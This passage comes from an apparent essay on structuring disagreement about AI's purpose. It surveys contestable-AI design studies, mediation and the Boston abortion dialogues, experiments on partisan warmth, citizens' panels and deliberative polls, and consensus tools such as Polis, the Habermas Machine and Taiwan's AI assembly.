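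Unpaid work limits who can take part in all five procedures. Jones notes that women who do both a paid job and most of the housework have less time for politics, so a process that rewards persistence can reproduce the inequality it should expose. Paying people for their time and providing childcare would help. A convener with little money should probably start by publishing reasons and setting an expiry date, because neither requires opponents to campaign continuously.

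### Agonistic AI design

Researchers have also tried to build Mouffe's ideas into AI systems. Contestable AI is AI that people can dispute at every stage, from its design to its individual decisions. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes it with the metaphor of an "Agonistic Arena", where conflict between citizens and the operators of a public system is useful.

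The researchers turned the Arena metaphor into an infographic and tested it in five workshops, where 18 practitioners redesigned an existing public AI system to make it easier to contest. The researchers identified nine mechanisms in the ten resulting concept designs, but traced only four to the Arena. Three others, including explanations and notifications, treated the system as a black box that needed more transparency. The last two gave the machine more authority, for instance by having it assess all citizens every year. The designers often returned to other ideas about what public AI is for, even with the metaphor in front of them.

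A city can explain a decision without justifying it. For example, it might tell a landlord which data led an AI system to flag a suspected illegal holiday let, but not why the city should police holiday lets in this way. Alfrink and colleagues found that most of the designs offered only explanations, which give people little to argue with if they object to the policy itself.

People also need to be able to act on the information they receive. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, call transparency meaningful if it relates to people's lives and enables them to act. They discuss the example of Turkopticon, a tool that exposed the behaviour of people who commissioned work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform had kept workers from sharing such information, and the tool let them act together to get better jobs.

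*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), an earlier study by Alfrink's group, notes that research on contestability mainly covers appeals by individuals and participation in the early stages of development. A driver might be able to contest a parking fine from an AI system, for example, but not the council's decision to use the system. Disputes over AI's purpose are mostly about decisions like the council's.

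Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, built an image generator that shows users competing interpretations of their request. It searches Wikipedia for related pages and ranks them by controversy, measured as total edits per editor. A language model then uses the top pages to suggest images that challenge common assumptions, and gives a reason for each. The user must choose an interpretation before getting any images. One participant who asked for the signing of "the Declaration of Independence" saw suggestions based on Haiti's declaration, and realised they had thought only of the American one.

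Twenty-nine students at one American university each made a collage of ten images with an ordinary generator, then improved it with three other generators. The researchers recorded how often an image went beyond what the student already had in mind.

| Generator | Images that went beyond the student's original idea |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% |
| Adds demographic diversity automatically | 5% |
| Suggests more detailed requests | 10% |
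| Shows competing interpretations | 33% |

Students felt more in control with the agonistic version than with the one that added diversity without asking them, and they found its diversity more authentic. This suggests that people accept a challenge to their assumptions more readily when they can see the reasons for it and still make the choice. But nobody in the study had to accept an image they disliked, so the study had no losers. All the students used the ordinary generator first, so its low figure is hard to compare with the others.

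In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) studied a task closer to a public decision. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third simply reflected on their work, a third followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between stakeholders, and a third received objections from an AI agent that argued on behalf of residents and city staff.

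Students with the agent edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with the written steps and 0.5 for those who only reflected. Some changes were clear improvements. After the agent objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed people on to the city's call centre.

However, all three groups reported that they had hardly reconsidered the goal of the design. The objections mainly improved the means of achieving it. Eleven of the 15 students with the agent also used its settings to shield some of their ideas from further criticism. An institution that can choose which of its policies critics may challenge is likely to protect some of them in the same way. Han and Martelaro caution that the agent could not show how common or important a concern was among real residents, so it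 was no substitute for asking them.

A chatbot could use the same approach. If a user asks whether a country should slow AI development, the chatbot could give the strongest case for each side and identify the value on which they differ, instead of blending the cases into one moderate answer. The image study gives some reason to expect that users would think harder about the question, but it provides no evidence on whether they would treat their opponents better afterwards.

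Together, the three studies had 92 participants, 74 of them students, and none had to live under a decision they had opposed, so the studies provide very little evidence about governance. A better test would give some school districts or city agencies the five procedures and leave comparable ones as they are. Researchers could then measure how long decisions took, how often they changed, and whether the losers stayed in the process and regarded it as legitimate. *The Compulsory Imaginary* leaves open which forums, members and procedures would suit decisions about artificial general intelligence, and calls this the most important question its findings raise.

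### Between states

In Mouffe's model of domestic politics, adversaries share democratic principles and institutions that can settle a contest for the time being, but rival states may share neither. In *Agonistics* (2013), she accepts that the model cannot simply be transferred to relations between states. She argues instead for a multipolar order, in which several regional powers would each follow their own political and economic model and none would dominate the rest.

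Her reasoning resembles her third premise. She argues that American dominance after the Cold War left opponents of the United States few legitimate ways to resist, so some turned to violence. She also rejects proposals for a worldwide democracy, which she expects would impose Western institutions on everyone. Other societies might protect human dignity in ways that do not look like Western democracy.

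The theory therefore requires less agreement between states than within them. Governments don't have to agree on liberty and equality, but each has to accept that the others will continue to exist and live by different values. For AI, this would mean that the United States and China could leave open what AI is for, as long as neither used AI to impose its own answer on the other. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising reached a similar view.

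A multipolar order has serious problems of its own. Although it protects governments from one another, it does not protect citizens from their own governments, so it may permit within each region the kind of exclusion that Mouffe opposes in domestic politics. A balance among several powers also does not guarantee peace, as the outbreak of war in Europe in 1914 showed. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI could end the balance altogether.

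Mutual tolerance is hardest to apply to dangers that cross borders. A state can run its schools by its own values without harming its neighbours, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control would not stay in the region that chose to take the risk. States that agreed to leave one another's AI alone would still have to agree on which dangers justified an exception.

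## Mediated dialogue between committed opponents

Mouffe wants enemies to become adversaries but gives conveners little help in bringing that about. One practical way to try is mediation, in which an outsider with no power to decide the dispute helps the parties talk. Most mediators seek a settlement, but when neither side will give up its aim, a mediator can still try to improve how the two sides understand and treat each other.

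### Two kinds of mediation

In problem-solving mediation, the mediator looks for the interests behind the parties' positions. A position is what a party demands, and an interest is its reason for demanding it. Roger Fisher and William Ury made the distinction famous in *Getting to Yes*. The Program on Negotiation's *Principled Negotiation*, a guide from Harvard Law School, presents their method as an alternative to both hard bargaining and making concessions to preserve the relationship.

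Suppose a university demands a copy of a lab's model and the lab refuses. The university wants to check the model for bias, and the lab wants to keep competitors from copying it. If the university's researchers study the model on the lab's computers, both sides get what they need, even though their demands were incompatible.

This approach is less useful when no further interest lies behind a party's reason for a demand. If a campaigner opposes superintelligence because they believe humans should never create their own successors, a mediator who asks for the interest behind that belief will hear the same belief again. The parties might settle a side issue, such as where people may protest outside the lab, but not the main one.

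Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, start from a different view of what people want from a mediator. They argue that conflict disturbs people mainly because of how it makes them behave. People feel weaker and less sure of themselves, and become more suspicious and self-absorbed. They then treat their opponents with more hostility, and the opponents respond in kind.

A transformative mediator tries to support "empowerment", in which a party becomes calmer, clearer and better able to make decisions, and "recognition", in which it becomes more willing to understand the other side. Empowerment usually comes first, because people who feel vulnerable rarely open up to an opponent. The mediator must not push for either change or steer the parties towards a settlement. The parties make every decision, including how to run the conversation.

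Bush and Folger expect that people who have changed in this way will usually settle specific issues themselves if acceptable terms exist, and think the parties benefit from treating each other better even if none do. The US Postal Service adopted the model for workplace disputes, and research there found that employees highly valued this kind of improvement. But colleagues have to keep working together, so they have a reason to get along that rival campaigners may lack. Bush and Folger also acknowledge that part of their theory rests on a belief about human nature.

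### The Boston abortion talks

On 30 December 1994, a gunman named John Salvi killed two receptionists and wounded five other people at two abortion clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts. The state's governor and Boston's Catholic cardinal called for leaders on both sides of the abortion dispute to talk. In July 1995 the Public Conversations Project, a Boston group that applied methods from family therapy to public disputes, invited six women to four confidential meetings.

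Three of the six participants supported abortion rights: Nicki Nichols Gamble, who ran Planned Parenthood in Massachusetts; Melissa Kogut of the abortion-rights group Mass NARAL; and Anne Fowler, an Episcopal priest. The other three opposed abortion: Madeline McComish, the president of Massachusetts Citizens for Life; Frances Hogan, a lawyer who led Women Affirming Life; and Barbara Thorp, who directed the Catholic archdiocese's Pro-Life Office. They later told their story together in the Boston Globe, in *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001).

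The organisers did not ask participants to seek compromise. According to Beyond Intractability's *Contradictory Thoughts About Dialogue*, the project never used the term "common ground", because it would have scared people away. Even so, Hogan feared a scandal if people thought she saw abortion as a matter on which reasonable people could differ. Kogut wondered how to justify the time to her board.

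The women agreed to these rules.

- They would speak for themselves and not for their organisations.
- They would not interrupt, grandstand or attack one another personally.
- They would not argue for their cause.
- They would use words that everyone could at least tolerate.
- They would keep the meetings secret unless all six agreed on how to make them public.

The first meeting, in September 1995, was gruelling because the participants could not agree on what to call each other. Five of them accepted "prolife" and "prochoice", but Gamble never called the other side "prolife" because she considered her own cause prolife too. One side rejected "unborn baby" and the other rejected "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus". In another early session they listed "hot buttons", words that made it hard for them to think clearly, such as "murderers" and "products of conception".

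After the fourth meeting they decided to continue. By the time they published their article in January 2001, they had talked for more than 150 hours. NPR's *The Public Conversations Project* (2003) reports that the meetings went on for seven years in all.

The talks changed how the women spoke in public. About a year after the shootings, a Globe reporter who didn't know about the meetings noticed that some activists had toned down their language. Hogan said on national radio that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. She added that calmer language was "also better politics", because it reached people who would not otherwise have listened. What's Up Newp (2022) reports that the women also told their organisations to treat the other side with respect.

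They began to protect each other as well. In February 1996 Donald Spitz, an activist from Virginia who had called Salvi's attack a "righteous deed", planned to come to Boston. McComish wrote to tell him he was not welcome, and Hogan and Thorp signed the letter. Spitz objected but stayed away. The prolife leaders also warned Gamble privately when they thought she might be in imminent physical danger.

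The women became friends, but none moved towards the other side on abortion, and all six said their views had become firmer. They concluded that their differences reflected two irreconcilable world views. While writing the article, they reached an impasse over whether one side could cite the Declaration of Independence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons of Boston's secret abortion talks* (2022), McComish calls the realisation that "we were never going to agree" a breakthrough.

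They did not reach full meta-consensus either. Hogan told the Globe that she respected the person on the other side but not the position. Opponents can therefore hold a useful dialogue without first accepting each other's values as legitimate.

It is hard to tell how much the talks achieved beyond the group, because most of the evidence comes from the participants and nobody can know what would have happened without the meetings. The Christian Science Monitor says that rhetoric in Boston's abortion dispute was toned down only "a bit". The National Catholic Reporter suggests that calmer language may have helped end the violence, but so might Salvi's arrest and better security at clinics. The private warnings are stronger evidence, because the two sides probably would not have exchanged them as strangers. HuffPost describes a similar case in Buffalo, where a law enforcement official said that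 a coalition that grew out of such dialogues had prevented serious trouble.

### How to run the dialogue

The Public Conversations Project had developed its method earlier, in 18 sessions with people who were not necessarily leaders. Its founders describe the steps in an article published by the Context Institute. The list below gives those steps and adds the Boston group's rule on publication.

1. The facilitators speak to each person separately, then send a written invitation. It asks people to come as individuals who will listen, not as representatives who will persuade.
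2. Participants eat together before anyone reveals which side they are on. Many said later that they couldn't guess, and that this weakened their stereotypes. Well-known leaders will have to skip the guessing.
3. They agree on rules and vocabulary. Anyone may decline to answer a question.
4. The facilitator asks about each person's own experience of the issue, then about what is "at the heart of the matter" for them. Everybody has a minute to think and two minutes to answer.
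5. The facilitator asks what doubts or conflicts people feel within their own view.
6. Participants question one another freely, out of curiosity and not to score points.
7. They discuss how the session went and decide together what, if anything, to make public.

The answers to the question about doubts show why the ban on persuasion matters. One opponent of abortion admitted being unsure about the case of a 13-year-old girl raped by her uncle. A supporter of abortion rights did not know whether she would have an abortion after three months of pregnancy. In a debate, the other side could have used either statement against the person who made it.

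This method shares Bush and Folger's aim but gives the facilitator much more control over the conversation. *From diatribe to dialogue on divisive public issues*, by the founders of Essential Partners, explains that the rules and formats are meant to stop people from repeating the old argument. Leaders who have debated each other for years probably need that structure more than neighbours do.

### Experiments on dialogue

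Randomised experiments can show the effects of a conversation, though most study strangers who talk for a few minutes. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, had 478 Americans talk by video with a supporter of the other party for about 12 minutes. All of them described their perfect day, but only some knew their partner's party. Those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale.

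In a second experiment, with 338 people, some pairs instead discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. These conversations did not significantly increase warmth. People who talked about their own party's strengths also felt less listened to.

In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* (De Jong, 2024), 582 Labour and Conservative voters discussed immigration or redistribution in ten-minute text chats. Sympathy for the other side's voters rose by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, and willingness to discuss politics with them also rose. Opinions on the issues did not change significantly. Sympathy rose less when the two people in a chat disagreed more, which suggests that such discussions may have less effect on committed opponents.

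One explanation is that predictable disagreement teaches people nothing new about their opponents. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,983 Americans and a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties. Hostility fell most, by about 11 percent, when the chatbot claimed to support the opposing party but agreed with the participant on an issue. It had no reliable effect when it claimed to support the opposing party and disagreed.

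Kim and colleagues suggest that opponents can also be warmer or more reasonable than people expected. The Boston group had moments like this. A year after the shootings, Fowler and Gamble led a memorial service for the victims, and Fowler was moved to see Hogan and Thorp walk in.

Other research has tested more intensive workshops and trained canvassers. Brown University's *Couples Therapy for a Divided America* (2025) summarises a trial that randomly assigned students at four universities to either a workshop modelled on marriage counselling or surveys alone. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019) reports three experiments with 6,869 voters, in which canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the experiment on immigrants, arguments alone had no effect, but conversations in which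 canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other reduced prejudice.

| Conversation | Soon afterwards | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Video call about a perfect day | Warmer feelings | No effect after 3 months |
| Text chat about a disputed issue | Warmer feelings, more willingness to talk | Only the willingness to talk, after 2–3 weeks |
| Conversation with a chatbot | Less hostility if it defied expectations | Most effects gone after a month |
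| Student workshop | Less polarisation | Some effects remained after 6 months |
| Canvassing with personal stories | Less prejudice | Still present after 4 months, but small |

The lasting effect of the stories about immigrants was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Brown University's *Political ‘couples therapy’ could heal a divided America, study finds* (2021) reports that after six months the students still showed less unconscious bias and more willingness to donate to projects against polarisation.

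Personal stories and good listening seem to have different effects. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), canvassers talked to 1,485 people about unauthorised immigration. Hearing a story about an immigrant changed people's attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening improved their opinion of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive. This result is useful for a dialogue that aims only to get the parties to treat each other better. It also means that the ban on persuasion is not completely neutral, since personal stories can persuade people even when nobody is arguing.

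Arguing for the other side may also help. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend either their own view or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing, and found that defending the opposite view reduced animosity. The Boston rules would not have allowed such a debate, but a facilitator could use the written version between meetings.

None of these experiments resembles 150 hours of talks between leaders. The women in Boston kept meeting, so their trust had less chance to fade. A convener who can pay for only one session should expect goodwill but not a lasting relationship.

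### Opposed camps in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's project and the workshop behind the joint statement of November 2025 brought together people who disagree about AI, but both dealt more with what AI will do than with what it is for.

A dialogue modelled on the one in Boston could bring together three senior people from frontier labs and three campaigners who want to ban superintelligence. They might start by agreeing not to use the words "doomer" or "reckless". When asked about their doubts, a lab researcher might admit to wondering whether competition is just an excuse for speed, and a campaigner that a ban could delay a cure for a sick relative.

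The campaigners and the labs could then agree on a private way to warn each other, without either side having to change its mind about superintelligence. For example, the campaigners could tell a lab about a threat against its staff, and the lab could correct a false rumour before the campaigners repeated it.

### Pacifying the weaker side

Mediation can calm the weaker side without giving it anything. A lab, for example, can go on building its model while it talks with campaigners. Bush and Folger describe a rival theory in which conflict is a struggle to dominate or to resist domination, and a weak party needs help to organise and gain support. Dialogue might make organising harder, because campaigners who befriend the lab's staff may hesitate to embarrass them.

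The Boston talks are only a partial answer to this objection. Both sides led established organisations and toned down their language, and all six women became firmer in their views. None of them could have ended the dispute by changing her organisation's policy. A lab, by contrast, can release a model or hold it back, so a calmer dispute benefits a lab that is already doing what it wants.

The experiments don't remove the worry either. Most people in de Jong's study kept their opinions, but people can keep an opinion but stop fighting for it. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, feelings became friendlier, but there was no improvement on nine measures related to democratic accountability, such as refusing to vote for one's own party's candidates when they violate democratic norms.

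A convener can reduce the risk by making clear that nobody has to suspend a campaign, lawsuit or strike to take part. Someone other than the lab should pay for the talks, and the lab should not be allowed to advertise them as public consultation. Every few meetings, the facilitator should ask the weaker side privately whether the talks are still worth its time.

### Secrecy and accountability

Secrecy let the Boston women speak honestly and protected them from their own supporters. But it also prevented members of their organisations from objecting to the meetings or asking what their leaders had said. Because all six had to agree before going public, any one of them could have kept the talks secret indefinitely.

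The secrecy was easier to defend because the women were not making policy. Secret talks between labs and government officials would be harder to justify because their decisions affect people outside the room. Rival labs that secretly agreed to slow down might also break competition law.

Participants can keep individual remarks confidential but announce at the start who is meeting, who is paying and which subjects are excluded. If this announcement would endanger them, they can instead set a date for disclosing the talks, so that the talks don't stay secret indefinitely by default. If they begin to discuss a decision they have the power to make, such as when to release a model, they should move it to a process the public can see and challenge.

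## Citizens' panels and software that maps opinion

Most of the methods so far bring together people who already have a position to defend. A citizens' panel instead puts the question to members of the public chosen by lot. Panel members have their own views about what AI is for, but few have a job or a campaign that depends on the answer, so it is easier for them to change their minds. For groups too large to meet, software such as Polis can map how thousands of people vote on one another's statements.

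### How a citizens' panel works

A typical panel has five stages.

1. The organisers send invitations to a large random sample. From the people who accept, they draw a smaller group by lot that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region.
2. Members receive written briefing material, which people on each side of the dispute should have checked.
3. Expert witnesses and interested groups present evidence and answer questions.
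4. Members discuss the evidence in small groups. Trained facilitators make sure that everyone gets to speak.
5. The panel writes a report with recommendations and sends it to whoever commissioned it.

A panel chosen by lot can still be unrepresentative. As Pow and Garry note in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* (2023), older, better-educated and more politically interested people are more likely to accept an invitation. Matching the panel to the population reduces this problem, but the organisers have to decide which characteristics to match. For a panel on AI, they should probably include attitudes to AI, or enthusiasts could make up most of the panel.

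A small panel can also miss a rare view. If 2 percent of the public believes that nobody should ever build superintelligence, a random panel of 50 people has a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of including nobody who holds that view. The organisers can invite someone who does to speak as a witness.

When the parties disagree about AI's purpose, the wording of a panel's question can favor one side. "How can our country get the benefits of AI safely?" assumes that the country should go ahead, while "Should any company be allowed to build superintelligence?" leaves that open. The parties should agree on the question before the panel meets, or the panel should be free to rewrite it. The choice of witnesses can also favor one side, so besides experts on the facts, the panel should hear somebody from each party explain what that party wants and why.

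The dispute comes up again when the panel writes its report. If the report has to be a consensus, members who disagree about ends can only delete sentences until nobody objects to the rest. Publishing the votes on each recommendation, with a minority report, is usually more informative. Ireland's citizens' assembly voted on abortion by secret ballot in 2017 and published the counts, which showed a clear majority for legalisation and a substantial minority against. A year later, voters repealed the constitutional ban by about two to one.

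### Deliberative polls

Unlike a citizens' assembly, which writes recommendations, a deliberative poll only measures opinion before and after discussion, so its participants never have to agree on a text. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method in 1988. Participants fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts, and then fill in the questionnaire again.

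Ordinary polls indicate only broadly how people might judge a proposal, as Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Many respondents have never thought about the question and make up an answer on the spot. A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what the public would think if it had time to learn about the issue.

Private questionnaires suit a dispute about purpose, because nobody has to give in for the group to finish its work. But participants can only choose among the options on the questionnaire, whereas an assembly can propose something its organisers hadn't thought of.

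### Evidence from Northern Ireland

In 2007 researchers held a deliberative poll on schools in Omagh, a Northern Irish town where a bomb had killed 29 people less than a decade earlier. Most children in the region attended either mainly Catholic or mainly Protestant schools. According to Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland*, 565 parents answered the first questionnaire, 250 said they were willing to attend, and 127 spent a day discussing how schools could share pupils, teachers and buildings.

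These figures are from the researchers' presentation, *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), by Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were open to reason | 37% | 46% |
| Catholics who thought Protestants were trustworthy | 49% | 58% |
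| Protestants who thought Catholics were trustworthy | 47% | 62% |
| Support for partnerships between the closest schools | 60% | 72% |
| Support for teaching pupils in mixed classes | 79% | 80% |
| Support for keeping all existing types of school | 60% | 43% |

Parents also learned a lot. The share who knew that schools had to offer 14-year-olds at least 24 subjects rose from 21 to 74 percent.

These results are encouraging for a divided town, but fewer than a quarter of the surveyed parents took part, and those least willing to talk with the other community probably stayed at home. Participants filled in the second questionnaire on the same day, and in other experiments the goodwill from a short conversation has often faded within months. The parents also may not have disagreed much about goals, since they all wanted good schools for their children and most supported mixed classes before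 the day began.

The poll had some influence. In 2013 a group advising the education minister cited it as evidence that parents supported sharing, and an official of the Catholic schools' council said it helped make a shared campus in Omagh possible. Newcastle University, which led the poll, collected this evidence to show the impact of its own research.

Pow and Garry studied how people discussed a harder question, whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. In March 2019, 49 people spent a day discussing this and what a united Ireland might look like. The study compared them with a citizens' assembly of 75 people who had spent two weekends on social care for older people. More than 90 percent of each group agreed that the discussion was respectful, and the constitutional group agreed more strongly. But 63 percent of the social care group said their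 views had changed, while 55 percent of the constitutional group said theirs had not.

One would expect this pattern if people can discuss a dispute over goals politely without resolving it. But the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the social care group had much longer to change its mind and both groups judged their own opinion change. Neither group had any power to decide, and people might be less polite if the result were binding.

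### Whether discussion polarises groups

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is less optimistic about group discussion. In 1999 he proposed a "law of group polarization", under which discussion usually moves a group's members to a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, he and two colleagues had separate small groups of liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and opinions within each group varied less.

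One cause is that group members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose six campaigners meet to discuss a ban on superintelligence. Each knows two arguments for the ban that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same single argument against it. After an hour of discussion, each knows twelve arguments for the ban and still only one against. Another cause is that people like to appear at least as committed as the rest of their group.

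Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes both causes. Its groups are mixed, its briefing material covers both sides, moderators keep a few people from dominating, and participants answer in private. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a 2019 poll of more than 500 American voters. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, reports that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed significantly on 22 of the 47 proposals they discussed. The researchers also surveyed a control group, so the result is less likely to reflect a nationwide shift in opinion.

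Sunstein's and Fishkin's findings are compatible, because they studied different kinds of group. In *Deliberating across Deep Divides*, Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues (2014) call talk among people on the same side "enclave deliberation". Most discussion of AI inside labs and campaign groups is probably of this kind. But mixing the groups is not always enough. Pow and Garry mention one study in which polarisation and prejudice between groups increased after deliberation, and another which suggests that hostile groups need some trust in each other before they start.

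Sunstein acknowledges that enclaves can also be useful, because people with little power may need to talk among themselves before they can argue their case confidently to others. A panel on AI and jobs, for example, could let people who have lost work to AI meet on their own before joining mixed groups.

### Polis

Polis is free software for online consultations. Participants write statements of up to 140 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which prevents arguments from taking over. It also makes the votes easy to analyse, because they form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.

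The software fills in missing votes with averages, reduces the table of votes to a two-dimensional map and divides the people on it into groups that voted similarly. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains that the software shows people different statements. It more often shows new statements and those that help to locate people on the map or seem likely to build consensus.

Polis then looks for statements that have support in every group. Its developers describe the formula in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

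estimated agreement = (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2).

The added numbers keep a few votes from counting too much. If only two members of a group have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 3/4, not 1. The statement's score is the product of the estimates for all the groups.

In this made-up example, group A has 70 percent of the voters and group B has 30 percent. Both groups are large enough that the added numbers make almost no difference.

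| | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Overall agreement | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote because the larger group likes it. The product favours statement 2, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one.

The formula can also favor a statement that most of the larger group rejects. In *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), Blair, de Raaij and colleagues use the same group sizes and consider a third statement, with 43 percent support in A and 100 percent in B. Its overall support is 60 percent, the same as for statement 2, but it scores higher, at 0.43. This happens because one supporter adds more to the percentage of a small group than to that of a large one. Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest level of support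 in any group, so it would rank statement 2 higher.

The scores also depend on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. When Blair and colleagues applied the formula to a survey about the 2007 French presidential election, it ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 candidates, although he had the highest overall approval. The ranking became less reliable when they removed votes. In a typical Polis consultation, the average participant votes on only about 15 percent of the statements. In simulations with so few votes, the ranking could even run opposite to the one based on complete data. Blair and colleagues grouped the voters only once, whereas Polis updates its groups as votes come in, so it may do somewhat better.

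They propose dropping the fixed groups. Every statement already splits the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't. A statement's score would depend on its support on both sides of each split, averaged over all splits. This gave much more stable rankings in their tests.

Polis resembles Q methodology, but participants write the statements themselves and don't have to rank them, so the votes don't show which of two popular aims matters more to people. A convener who needs to know that could take the most popular statements from Polis and ask a smaller group to rank them.

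### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses AI to write a statement that a whole group can accept. Google DeepMind researchers described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

1. Each member of a group of about five privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
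2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and selected the winners.
4. The members ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the one that came first.
5. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the members voted again.

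The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Comparing the system with experienced mediators would be a fairer test.

Members of a group agreed more about the issue after the AI-mediated discussions, but not after exchanging opinions directly. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer than the human ones, but no better at including the minority's view. After processing the criticisms, the system tended to give minorities more weight than their share of the group, although members' own opinions moved towards the majority position. A convener should therefore check who changed their mind as well as whether the group converged.

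Choosing a rule for combining the rankings is also a choice about ends. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers could change the rule to give minority views more weight. An earlier version of the system compared a rule that counted everyone equally with one that counted only the most dissatisfied member. If the question were whether to launch superintelligence, those two rules could select quite different statements from the same opinions, so the parties should agree on the rule before they see any drafts.

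*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a later paper, reports that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Seeing the AI's work might have changed their minds, but the study didn't show them any. Their reluctance is still a serious problem for a panel about AI, because the sceptics are one of the parties, and if they stay away the panel no longer represents the dispute. Google DeepMind is a party too, so its opponents have a reason to distrust a mediator it built.

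Other critics object to the aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should be designed to end in consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine people's ability to reason together. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that such tools take the politics out of political questions. Both objections have some force in a dispute over purpose. People who only write to a machine can't question their opponents, and a statement that everyone accepts is a poor guide to what they would do if they had to choose.

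### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice uses a language model to write a short list of statements rather than a single one. The list represents different opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. *Habermolt* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with working out the method's mathematical guarantees.

Suppose 100 people write down their views on superintelligence, and the organisers want five statements. Each statement should represent 20 people. The model looks for a statement that 20 of them would strongly endorse and adds it to the list. The organisers set those 20 people aside, and the model repeats the search with the other 80. If 40 people want to launch superintelligence soon, 40 want to wait for decades and 20 never want anyone to build it, the list should end up with about two statements for launching, two for waiting and one for a permanent ban. The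 two statements for launching might give different reasons, such as curing diseases and staying ahead of a rival country.

The Habermas Machine would search for one statement that all 100 could accept, and the 20 who want a ban might not find their view in it. A proportional list includes their view. But the list doesn't settle what to do, so it is more useful for starting a negotiation than for ending one. The guarantee also depends on how well the model predicts which statements people would endorse, so participants should check the list before the organisers publish it.

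### Taiwan's alignment assembly

Taiwan held the best-known government-run assembly on AI in March 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done about the problem. It chose 447 respondents who, as a group, matched the population in occupation, gender, location and other characteristics. They met online in groups of ten. AI helped run the discussions but made no proposals, and a participant had to persuade the other nine people in the group before an idea could go further.

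In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Tang says the government published draft laws in May 2024, all of them passed by July, and deepfake advertisements had disappeared from Taiwanese social media by the following year. But this is the account of the minister responsible, and a government under pressure to act against fraud might have passed similar laws without an assembly.

No one at those tables defended fraud, so participants mostly had to agree on how to stop it. Taiwan had earlier used Polis on a more divisive issue. In a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that a process using Polis led to half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules for Uber. Uber and taxi drivers had opposing interests, but a rule on insurance or licences can give something to both. That kind of compromise is harder when the question is whether to build a technology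 at all.

Belgium's government asked a more open question during its presidency of the European Union in 2024. Sixty people chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI, and sent their recommendations to the government. Neither assembly could make law. In October 2026 DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, called for the EU to give legal force to a proposed global assembly on AI. AI companies have also run their own panels, but the companies are parties to the dispute.

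### Agreement that avoids the conflict

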